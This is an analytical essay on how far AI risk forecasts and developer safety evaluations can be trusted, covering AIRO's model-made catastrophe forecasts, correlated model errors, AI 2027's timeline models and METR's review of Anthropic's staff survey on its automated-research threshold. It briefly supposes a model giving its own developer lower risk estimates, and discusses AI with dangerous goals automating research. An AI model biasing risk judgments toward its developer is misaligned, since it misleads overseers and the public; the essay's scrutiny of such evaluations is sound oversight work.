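In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of catastrophe forecasts made entirely by language models. According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), AIRO uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, with only one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

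According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale and a list of key sources. The institute repeats this every week and publishes the median alongside each model's forecast. Here are the first medians for an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, beside two sets of human estimates:

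| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRO's four models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| The institute's expert panel, spring 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The models gave higher estimates than the current expert panel, so they did not just repeat its medians. Their estimates were much closer to those of the 2022 tournament's AI experts, whose figures have been online for years. The similarity covers only three numbers and could be due to chance or sound reasoning, but repeating well-known estimates would also produce it.

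For 2050, the models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The headline figure of 6% is the median, which for four numbers is the average of the middle two, so it would have been the same if Opus 5 had answered 0.01%. A median of 6% and a maximum of 7.5% also imply that Fable 5.1 answered at least about 4.5%, three times as much as Opus 5. Anthropic made both models, so a model's developer does not determine its forecast. These fairly high estimates do not suggest that the two companies have trained their models to play down the danger, though a company that presents itself as the careful builder might not object to a high number.

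Weekly searches could also create a new loop. AIRO's forecasts are now on the web, and unless the institute excludes its own pages from the search results, the models can use the previous week's forecasts as evidence. The lists of key sources should help outsiders notice this, but a page can influence a forecast without appearing on those lists.

### What a good forecasting record supports

The Forecasting Research Institute trusts the models mainly because of their accuracy on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind submitted the systems it named. AIRO's first four models came from other companies and run in a different setup, so they could be more or less accurate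 than those systems.

"Indistinguishable" means that the data showed no clear difference between the two, which does not prove that they are equal. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment is an interested party, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, concluded that apparent parity could still be due to luck or leakage, in which a model has already seen the answer.

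Forecasters can also score well on some of the questions by copying. ForecastBench takes these questions from prediction platforms and gives forecasters the current market price. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August had scored worse than the price they were given, and that none had clearly beaten it after allowing for the number of comparisons. A program that repeated the price would therefore have outscored most of them. Copying the price is sensible when the market is good, but a high score earned that way is little evidence of how the forecaster would do without a market price.

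Even if the models really did match human forecasters, that would be weak support for the 12.3%, because the two groups in the 2022 tournament had similar records on resolved questions but disagreed widely about extinction. Good Judgment reports that many superforecasters also told the institute that AI does well where data are plentiful and struggles where they are sparse. A good record is a reason to take the models' forecasts for the next year or two seriously, at least on subjects like those in the test.

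One advantage of language models over human experts is that they could answer enough questions to show whether they generally overestimate the probability of rare events. Researchers would need to ask about rare events whose outcomes can be checked, such as bank failures and dam collapses. A model could be well calibrated on those and still be wrong about AI.

### How many experts several models are worth

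Taking the median of four models' estimates helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro without web search on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 and hardly changed when Spiro removed 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models were equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones, while the formula for the effective number of experts gives 1.2.

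But Spiro's measure overstates the problem. It defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so the randomness of the outcome affects everyone's error on a question in the same way. Suppose two people estimate the chance of heads for a fair coin, and each typically misses 50% by 10 percentage points, independently of the other. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each person's own mistakes have a variance of 0.01, so the correlation between their errors, measured in Spiro's way, would be 0.25/0.26, or 0.96, even though their mistakes about the coin are unrelated. Spiro compares the 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, taken from earlier research. A fair comparison would score human forecasters in the same way on the same questions.

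All three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of shared error because a bias that large is unlikely to be luck over 568 questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also avoids the coin problem, because its 15 small models estimated quantities with fixed true values. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by methods that limit the effect of extreme items. If the errors of AIRO's four much larger models were also correlated at 0.65, the four would be worth about 1.4 independent models. In the study, errors were not noticeably more correlated within model families than between them, so AIRO's rule of one model per family may offer little protection against shared error.

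*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) likewise found high correlations between leading models, but the choice of models still mattered. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy on its own, but it was the hardest model to replace in the best combination because its forecasts were the least like the others'. AIRO selects models for general ability, and its first ensemble came from only two companies.

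In a second test, Spiro examined whether people had absorbed the models' errors. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Spiro compared the Metaculus community's last forecast before that month with its first after 1 February 2023. The forecasts had moved slightly towards the answers that the three models later gave, but general movement towards the truth explained the shift. This is weak evidence that people had not absorbed the errors, because the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size. In addition, by February 2023 ChatGPT had been out for two months and none of the three models had been released.

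The third test compared the subjects on which people and models went wrong. Before ChatGPT, their errors were similar across five subjects, with a correlation of 0.87. On technology, both overestimated the chance of "yes" by 25 percentage points. The correlation later fell to −0.28, but that change could easily be chance because there were only 60 later questions. Spiro infers that the models learned human biases from their training data. Sixteen early questions on technology are too few to prove this, but if it is true, the models are a poor independent check on human forecasters because they share the same biases.

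### Simulated expert panels

Some researchers ask a single model to play a whole panel of experts. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave one model five roles, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and had it summarise the panel's views between rounds. To test accuracy, they hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other systems' scores. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 playing the experts, the estimates correlated with the real scores at 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for simple averages of the other scores.

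When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the systems and benchmarks, the correlations on two of the three benchmarks fell below zero. Always guessing the average of the other scores gives a correlation of exactly −1, because leaving out a high score lowers that average. Restoring the systems' names brought back most of the accuracy. Using the names is legitimate, since a human expert would use them too. But the panel could draw on extensive published information about those systems, and no such record exists for AI catastrophes.

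Lorenz and Fritz then compared simulated panels with human ones. In one study of malware risk, GPT-5.1's panel differed from a human panel by an average of 5 percentage points, while that human panel differed from a second human panel by an average of 16.6. At least one of the human panels must therefore have been wrong by an average of at least 8.3 points, and the model's agreement with the first panel does not show which.

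In another comparison, on ransomware, the simulated panels estimated much lower ransom payments than the human experts did. Lorenz and Fritz read the models' reasoning and found that most of the simulated experts had started from the average over all successful attacks, including those where the victim paid nothing. After they reworded the question, GPT-5.1's panel came within 6% of the human median. The correction was justified, but they had looked for a fault because the panels disagreed with the humans. They might not have noticed an ambiguity that brought the models' estimates closer to the humans'.

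The five roles added little variety. In the first round, different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points, while the same role on different models differed by 4.8. After the panel's discussion, the difference between roles fell to 0.5 points, while the difference between models was still 4.4. Someone who saw only the final round would mistake agreement among roles on the same model for consensus. Based on these results, Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from first-round answers and from disagreement between models.

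The human ransomware estimates came from nine cybersecurity experts whom Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) recruited for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Fritz also co-wrote that paper, so the two papers should not count as separate confirmations that simulated experts resemble real ones. Murray and colleagues built nine models of cyberattacks and compared human and simulated experts on one of them. Each model combines the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage.

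The simulated experts' probabilities closely followed the humans', but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often much lower. The simulated experts also gave a lower total risk and expressed less uncertainty, and the gap in total risk widened as the AI in the scenario became more capable. Small differences compound because the factors are multiplied together. If a panel matched the humans on the chance of success but was 30% lower on each of the other three factors, its total risk would be about 66% lower (1 − 0.7³). Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

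Comparing a model's answers with experts' answers cannot show that the experts were right. A high correlation does not even show that the two sets of answers are close. Suppose experts give three risks 10%, 20% and 40%, a model gives them 5%, 10% and 20%, and the true figures are 1%, 2% and 4%. Every pair of these lists has a correlation of 1, yet the experts' figures are ten times too high and the model's are five times too high. If the model learned from what the experts wrote, even identical answers would be weak evidence that the experts were right, because the answers would match either way.

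### Claude's ratings of Claude's work

Developers also use their models to measure activity inside their own companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models, so Claude models helped judge how much of the work Claude had led.

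The estimate for February was under 1%, so the rater can't have wrongly credited Claude with much of the work that people led that month. If it had done so for a tenth of that work, the estimate would have been about 10%. But by August people and Claude may have shared far more of the work, and it is harder to decide who led a shared project.

Anthropic planned to have outside evaluators from several organisations monitor such measures, with access similar to that of its internal risk teams. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined a related question, how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic gave METR confidential data but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Faster research would not validate the 26%, since better tools can speed up the work while people still lead it. The most direct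 way to validate the figure would be to have outsiders rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings.

### Testing for repetition

To test whether a model is reasoning or just repeating other people's forecasts, researchers can hide those forecasts from it. AIRO could run each model twice, once with ordinary web search and once with expert surveys, tournament results and AIRO's own dashboard blocked. A large difference between the two runs would show that the forecasts depend heavily on those pages. ForecastBench could likewise withhold the market price from some forecasters.

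Removing what a model learned in training is harder. Researchers could use a model whose training data ended before a survey was published, give it the evidence available to the respondents, and compare its answer with theirs. A match would still be less impressive if earlier surveys had given similar figures.

Another approach is to invent the expert opinion. Half of the runs would include a made-up expert median of 0.5%, and the other half a made-up median of 20%, with the same evidence in both. If the model's average forecasts were 2% and 12%, the change in the made-up median would have shifted its forecast by 10 percentage points, about half the difference between the two medians.

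Researchers can change the evidence while keeping the expert opinion the same. In the invented case, they could give a model the biologists' 2% estimate and then add that the testers had switched off the search tools. A model that weighs the evidence should usually raise its estimate or explain why the tools don't matter, while one that repeats the biologists will stay near 2%.

Researchers could test a language model for favouritism by asking it to estimate the risk from the same AI system and safeguards twice, naming the model's own developer in one version and a rival in the other. A model that consistently gave its own developer the lower risk would be unsuitable for judging that developer's products. Removing the names might not fix this, because a model may recognise its developer from the description.

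## Two published risk forecasts traced from source to reviewer

Researchers can rerun a language model with other people's forecasts hidden from it, but they can't do this with a human forecaster. When human forecasters publish their assumptions, reviews and revisions, however, outsiders can trace where a forecast came from and what each check changed. Two well-documented cases are Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI and the timeline behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027.

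### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith drafted *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) in 2021, while he was an analyst at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He wrote it for the organisation's Worldview Investigations project, although he said in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that the views were his own and not his employer's. Open Philanthropy paid the person who supplied the forecast and was also a likely user of it, because it funds work to reduce AI risk.

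He divided the argument for a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them gives the chance that the whole chain holds. In 2023, superforecasters working for Good Judgment estimated the same six:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its situation | 65% | 80% |
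| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5.1% | 0.2% |
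| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were twice as pessimistic as Carlsmith on the first three premises together, with estimates that multiply to 42% compared with his 21%. Their estimates for the last three multiply to 0.5%, and his to about 25%. The fifth premise alone accounts for a factor of eight in this gap, so the main disagreement is about whether people could stop power-seeking AI once it had done serious damage.

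Unlike the others, the sixth premise is partly a question of values. Someone who thinks a world run by AI might still be a good one will give it a low probability, even if they expect the same events as someone who gives it a high one. Without it, the product of the remaining probabilities is 5.4% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters.

The superforecasters' overall 1% is five times the product of their medians, which can happen even if everyone multiplies correctly. Suppose three forecasters assign probabilities to two premises. One gives both 10%, another gives 10% and 90%, and the third gives 90% and 10%. Both medians are 10%, so their product is 1%, but the forecasters' own products are 1%, 9% and 9%, with a median of 9%. A reader who multiplies published medians can get a figure that most of the forecasters would reject.

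### What the reviewers could correct

Open Philanthropy also asked people to review Carlsmith's draft, and published the reviews of those who agreed. The twelve reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Seven were below his 5% and five were above it, so the funder had not chosen only people who would endorse the figure. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his report.

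Most reviewers gave a probability for each of Carlsmith's premises. This format makes it easy to correct a probability that seems too high or too low, but it has no place for a route to catastrophe that Carlsmith left out. For example, the forecaster Eli Lifland pointed out that people might deploy dangerous systems that did not look attractive. His probabilities for the six premises multiply to 30%, but he put the chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35–40%.

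Some reviewers thought the chain of probabilities was misleading. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called 5% much too low and worried about the multi-stage fallacy. People may hesitate to give any single step an extreme probability, and the effect grows with every multiplication. If the right probability for each of six steps is 90% but a cautious reviewer gives each 70%, the product is 12% instead of 53%.

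The same caution can instead raise the estimate of catastrophe. If someone listed six things that must all go right for humanity to survive and gave each a 70% chance, the chance of survival would be 12% and the chance of catastrophe 88%. Soares and Lifland both thought this second framing deserved more attention. A reviewer who accepts Carlsmith's framing and carefully adjusts each number would not discover how much the estimate depends on that framing.

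Carlsmith took the objection seriously. In a reply on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he pointed to an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises and in the reverse form. He also argued, reasonably, that failing to split a claim into steps can hide how many things it requires. The reviewers identified this possible structural error in their written comments. Daniel Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Averaging the reviewers' answers premise by premise would have hidden that difference.

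Open Philanthropy then paid for the superforecasters' work, which the FTX Future Fund had started before it collapsed. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith writes that the superforecasters first answered alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform and updated their forecasts in May 2023. Good Judgment also improved on the original survey by asking them whether their direct estimate of catastrophe differed from the product of their six figures.

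Carlsmith made small changes to the published spreadsheet of individual forecasts, for example where a superforecaster's number seemed to contradict the written review. He discussed the changes with Good Judgment and disclosed them. Ideally, though, the person whose forecast was under review would not edit the reviewers' data.

The superforecasters' 1% is a valuable outside opinion on Carlsmith's premises, but it cannot validate the chain of premises, because the superforecasters used the same chain. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises, so if they omit a route to catastrophe, the review could omit it too. Two extra questions came closer to an independent test, because answering them did not require the six premises. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 and, if that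 happened, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply a 2.4% chance, which does not contradict the 1% because it covers 130 more years.

Carlsmith lowered his confidence in his own view only somewhat, because the written arguments had not moved him much and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on such distant questions. He also accepted that if higher numbers from them would have made him more worried, lower numbers had to make him less worried. He had probably expected lower numbers, which would justify a smaller change, but he had not recorded that prediction. Forecasters would find it harder to explain away an unwelcome review if they wrote down in advance how each possible result would change their estimates.

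### How METR measures a time horizon

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who gave two of the three highest estimates among Carlsmith's reviewers, later helped write AI 2027. Its timeline relies heavily on METR's measurement of time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task an AI agent is expected to complete with a given success rate, where length is the time a human expert needs. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the AI works.

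METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each AI agent on the tasks and fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. If t is the human time, h is the horizon at 50% success and b is the steepness of the curve, the predicted chance of success is:

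1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

With a two-hour horizon and b = 1, the agent would have an 80% chance of succeeding at a 30-minute task, 50% at a two-hour task and 20% at an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon would therefore be 30 minutes.

METR then plots the horizons of successive models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. METR warns that its tasks are tidier than most real work, and that the people it times know less about each task than an employee doing similar work would. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do an experienced employee's day of work.

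### From time horizons to AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might progress. The authors say they drew on extrapolated trends, war games, expert feedback and their own experience. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the authors began writing. By publication, they considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later.

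A technical supplement forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", which would do an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person. The simpler of its two models started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and asked when the horizon would be long enough. One forecaster thought tasks of about six weeks would do, while Lifland required ten years. Here is the approximate time to reach each threshold, assuming 167 working hours a month and leaving out the model's further adjustments:

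| Growth of the horizon | Six-week tasks | Ten-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months | 70 months | 114 months |
| Doubles every 4.5 months | 45 months | 73 months |
| First doubling takes 4.5 months, each later one 10% less | 29 months | 37 months |

The last row is the "superexponential" curve, to which the forecasters gave a probability of about 40%. Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on), so infinitely many doublings take only 45 months (4.5/0.1). The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months whatever its starting value, which is why raising the threshold from six weeks to ten years adds less than eight months.

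### An uninvited review

Hundreds of people commented on AI 2027 before publication, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, though some saw only parts of it. The most detailed published criticism of the timeline came from outside that process. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, worked through the public code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* in June 2025.

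titotal objected that the forecasters had given the 10% reduction no range of uncertainty, though it largely determined the result. Another user had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation's median for a superhuman coder was still 2035. titotal also fitted a different curve to METR's data about equally well. One curve predicted an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months, so the data could not choose between them.

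The forecasters fitted a curve to scores on the RE-Bench research tasks to estimate when AI would match the best human. This would have given their preferred model a second source of evidence, but titotal found that the simulation instead used dates the forecasters had entered by judgment. A graph that members of the team shared as AI 2027's prediction did not come from the model.

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it. He and Kokotajlo then paid titotal a $500 bounty in thanks, accepted that the graph was not representative, and dropped one of their arguments for the superexponential curve. They still thought a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility, and defended using judgment where data were lacking. They also considered their timeline model the best available and challenged others to build a better one.

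That defence is reasonable for a forecast that readers understand to be mostly judgment, but weaker for one that looks like a calculation from data. When a reader suggested that the team had tuned the model's details to match their intuitions, Lifland replied that he had tried to avoid this but had probably done it to some extent. The outsider who checked the company's four probabilities in the invented case faced the same problem.

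Publishing the code made the review possible but did not guarantee it. *The practical value of flawed models* was written by someone who had already run the simulation and distrusted the superexponential curve enough to set its probability near zero, yet missed the full extent of the problem. Finding it took titotal, a critic with modelling experience and a great deal of spare time. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, is funded by donations and grants, according to the wiki entry *AI Futures Project*, but nobody had commissioned titotal's review.

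### Revisions and events up to late 2026

When titotal published, Lifland had already released a revised model whose two methods gave medians of 2029 and 2030. The group later built another model and began forecasting an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

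METR's updated series was a major reason for the revision, because it showed faster growth. The revision also relied partly on Kokotajlo's impression of Claude Opus 4.6, which had led him to reduce the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. With a constant doubling time of four months, that change alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimating that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. They chose to average by category first, although counting each prediction separately would have given a more flattering 75%. By August they put the pace at 70–90%.

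In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this estimate that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. They now expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of such an AI arriving before 2029.

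AI 2027's general expectation of rapid progress has held up well, although its superhuman coder is not due until early 2027. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of events and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress more than AI experts had. titotal's criticism of the 2025 model was that the data could not support so specific a curve. titotal offered no rival date, so the criticism would still be correct if a superhuman coder arrived on schedule.

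### One measurement in several forecasts

METR's series now supports many other claims about AI. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures directly from METR, and *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls the chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. A forum post, also titled *METR Time Horizons*, uses the same data to support a median estimate of three years until AGI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople repeatedly sharing the chart online.

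Reusing good data is sensible, but forecasts that rely on the same series will share its errors. If METR's human times were twice as long as they should be on every task, every horizon would also be doubled, and a forecast based on a four-month doubling time would be four months too early. If only the times for long tasks were too high, the horizons of recent models would be inflated more than those of older ones. The trend would then look too steep, and every forecast that extended it would be even further off. Treating agreement among these forecasts as independent confirmation would count the same evidence more than once.

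The series has also become less reliable for long tasks, where forecasters need it most. METR raised the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31 in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) stated that AI had nearly exhausted the expanded set. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities useful for AI research were getting harder to measure.

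The AI 2027 forecasters knew that they depended too much on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), they added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the uplift of an automated coder at 20 and the doubling time at five months. The uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

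Anthropic's staff surveys suggested faster growth. Reported uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, and after adjustments Kokotajlo estimated a doubling time of about 3.5 months. He chose five months partly because he deferred to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who both thought growth was slower. Using 3.5 months would have cut the wait from 21 months to 15.

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods "independently" gave nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. He had chosen the assumptions before seeing the results, which is a safeguard. Lifland had looked at some results first, which the forecasters disclosed. But one person, who already had a view about when the milestone would arrive, chose the assumptions for all three methods, and the methods share much of the same underlying model. The uplift and revenue estimates also both rely heavily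 on Anthropic. The methods' agreement deserves some weight, but much less than agreement between three teams that had never seen one another's work.

Similar agreement appeared after METR's assessment of Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, which pointed to nearly full automation of the company's research by the end of 2027. Todd described the extrapolation as "lining up with other methods". METR's estimate, the AI 2027 forecasters' November update and Todd's extrapolation all depend on information from Anthropic.

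Outsiders can rerun the AI 2027 forecasters' calculations, but not METR's full assessment, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator with the same access could interpret that material before seeing METR's estimate. For time horizons, another organisation could write its own tasks and time different people on them, giving forecasters a separate series to compare with METR's.

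## Safety evaluations in which a developer judges its own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a capability threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and the company itself decides whether its models have reached it. Anthropic had to make this judgment while METR was studying much the same question by measuring how fast Anthropic's models were improving. OpenAI and Google DeepMind make similar decisions about their own models. Outsiders could rerun the AI 2027 forecasters' code, but most of the evidence for a threshold decision is inside the company.

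### How a developer reaches a decision

A developer first writes the threshold, then chooses rule-out tests, which a model should fail if it is still well below the threshold. These tests are easier than the threshold itself, so a model that fails them can't have reached it, but a model that passes them may or may not have. Once models pass nearly all of them, the tests are saturated and no longer help the developer decide whether a model has reached the threshold.

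Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, released with the model, describes a process in which one internal team tests the model and writes a report, and a second internal team criticises it. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive then make the decision. Anthropic ran most of the tests, outsiders ran a few, and the company consulted external experts about the final results. Having a second team does separate those who check the results from those who supply them, but both teams work for the company that uses the results.

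The threshold at that time was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote Anthropic researcher. Opus 4.5 had just reached the scores at which the tests could no longer rule this ability out. Anthropic therefore also asked 18 employees who used the model heavily, and none thought it could do the whole job. The company expected to depend more on such judgments as models improved.

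Crossing the threshold would have required strong security and an argument that the model's alignment or monitoring kept the risk acceptable. Opus 4.5 already had the security, and Anthropic had promised to write such an argument for every future model that was clearly more capable. Anthropic pointed out that this would let it follow its policy without settling borderline cases. A developer that will take the same precautions either way has less reason to prefer one answer, but it may still prefer not to tell regulators and the public that it has crossed the threshold. A threshold that triggers no new precautions also offers little extra protection.

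### The survey of 16 staff

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low". The company worried that very rapid research could upset the balance of power between countries, or cause catastrophic harm if the AI systems doing it had dangerous goals. It argued that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was far from being able to fully automate research in AI or other key fields.

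By then, most of the automated tests were saturated, and the finding rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, which METR criticised in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May. According to the review, the survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 is the safety level linked to the threshold, and employees were told in the opening lines that their answers would be one of the main inputs in ruling that level in or out. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. This question appeared in a table whose heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

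METR thought the survey's title and opening might make employees more likely to give answers that ruled out the threshold, and that the table's heading might lead them to understate what the model could do. It did not think it was wrong to tell employees the survey's purpose.

The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would both have chosen it. If all 16 had thought the chance was 30%, the survey would have recorded unanimous agreement that it was unlikely, although few people would call a 30% chance very low.

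Five of the 16 survey participants first gave a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them directly to clarify what they meant, and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". Anthropic's summary of the survey was that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

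METR objected that 15 people had given an answer below 50% after the follow-up, and one had given no direct answer. In the summary of its original review, METR called it a significant problem that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR left the objection out of an updated version of the review because Anthropic was expected to correct the wording.

Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, which can bias the result even though following up on a confusing answer is sensible. Suppose eight employees think a model will probably meet the threshold and eight think it probably won't, and two in each group misread the question and give the opposite answer. The survey still shows eight on each side. If the company then contacts only those who answered "probably", it will correct two of the mistakes and end up with six answering "probably"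 and ten answering "probably not", without anyone lying or applying pressure. Similarly, the company in the invented case reread its policy only because the biologists' median was too high.

METR received only summaries of the follow-ups, but had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five employees hard. It considered the small sample a minor problem. A larger sample would have helped less than its size suggests, because colleagues who use the same model on similar work probably make similar mistakes. If their errors were correlated at 0.3, the 16 employees would provide about as much information as 2.9 independent experts.

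METR also questioned the argument that the survey was meant to support. Progress could become dangerously fast even if the model did not completely replace a researcher, for example if AI did all the programming, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the direction of the research. Anthropic also needed to show that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as weapons biology. METR thought this was probably true, but Anthropic had not argued for it.

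### Why METR agreed with the conclusion

Despite these criticisms, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. But METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shown METR some monitoring results and examples of the model's mistakes. This evidence helped, but it would not have been enough on its own.

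This was a real check, because METR's tests and the public's experience could have contradicted the survey. But most of that evidence became available only after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, by which time a dangerous model could already have caused harm.

METR recommended adding an answer option such as "less than 1%", or letting employees write in any percentage. It also asked for neutral wording, more respondents, and details of how long each person had used the model. These changes would cost very little compared with training a model.

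Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. It also let METR tell people throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed if the review had never been published. METR published both versions, so readers can see what the expected corrections resolved.

METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows that this kind of criticism can improve a report before publication. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft, a critique by Anthropic staff and interviews with key employees. METR listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues in an earlier version of its review, but 3 and 9 in the final version, partly because Anthropic had revised its report. METR also judged the redactions reasonable.

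### Why people misjudge how much AI helps them

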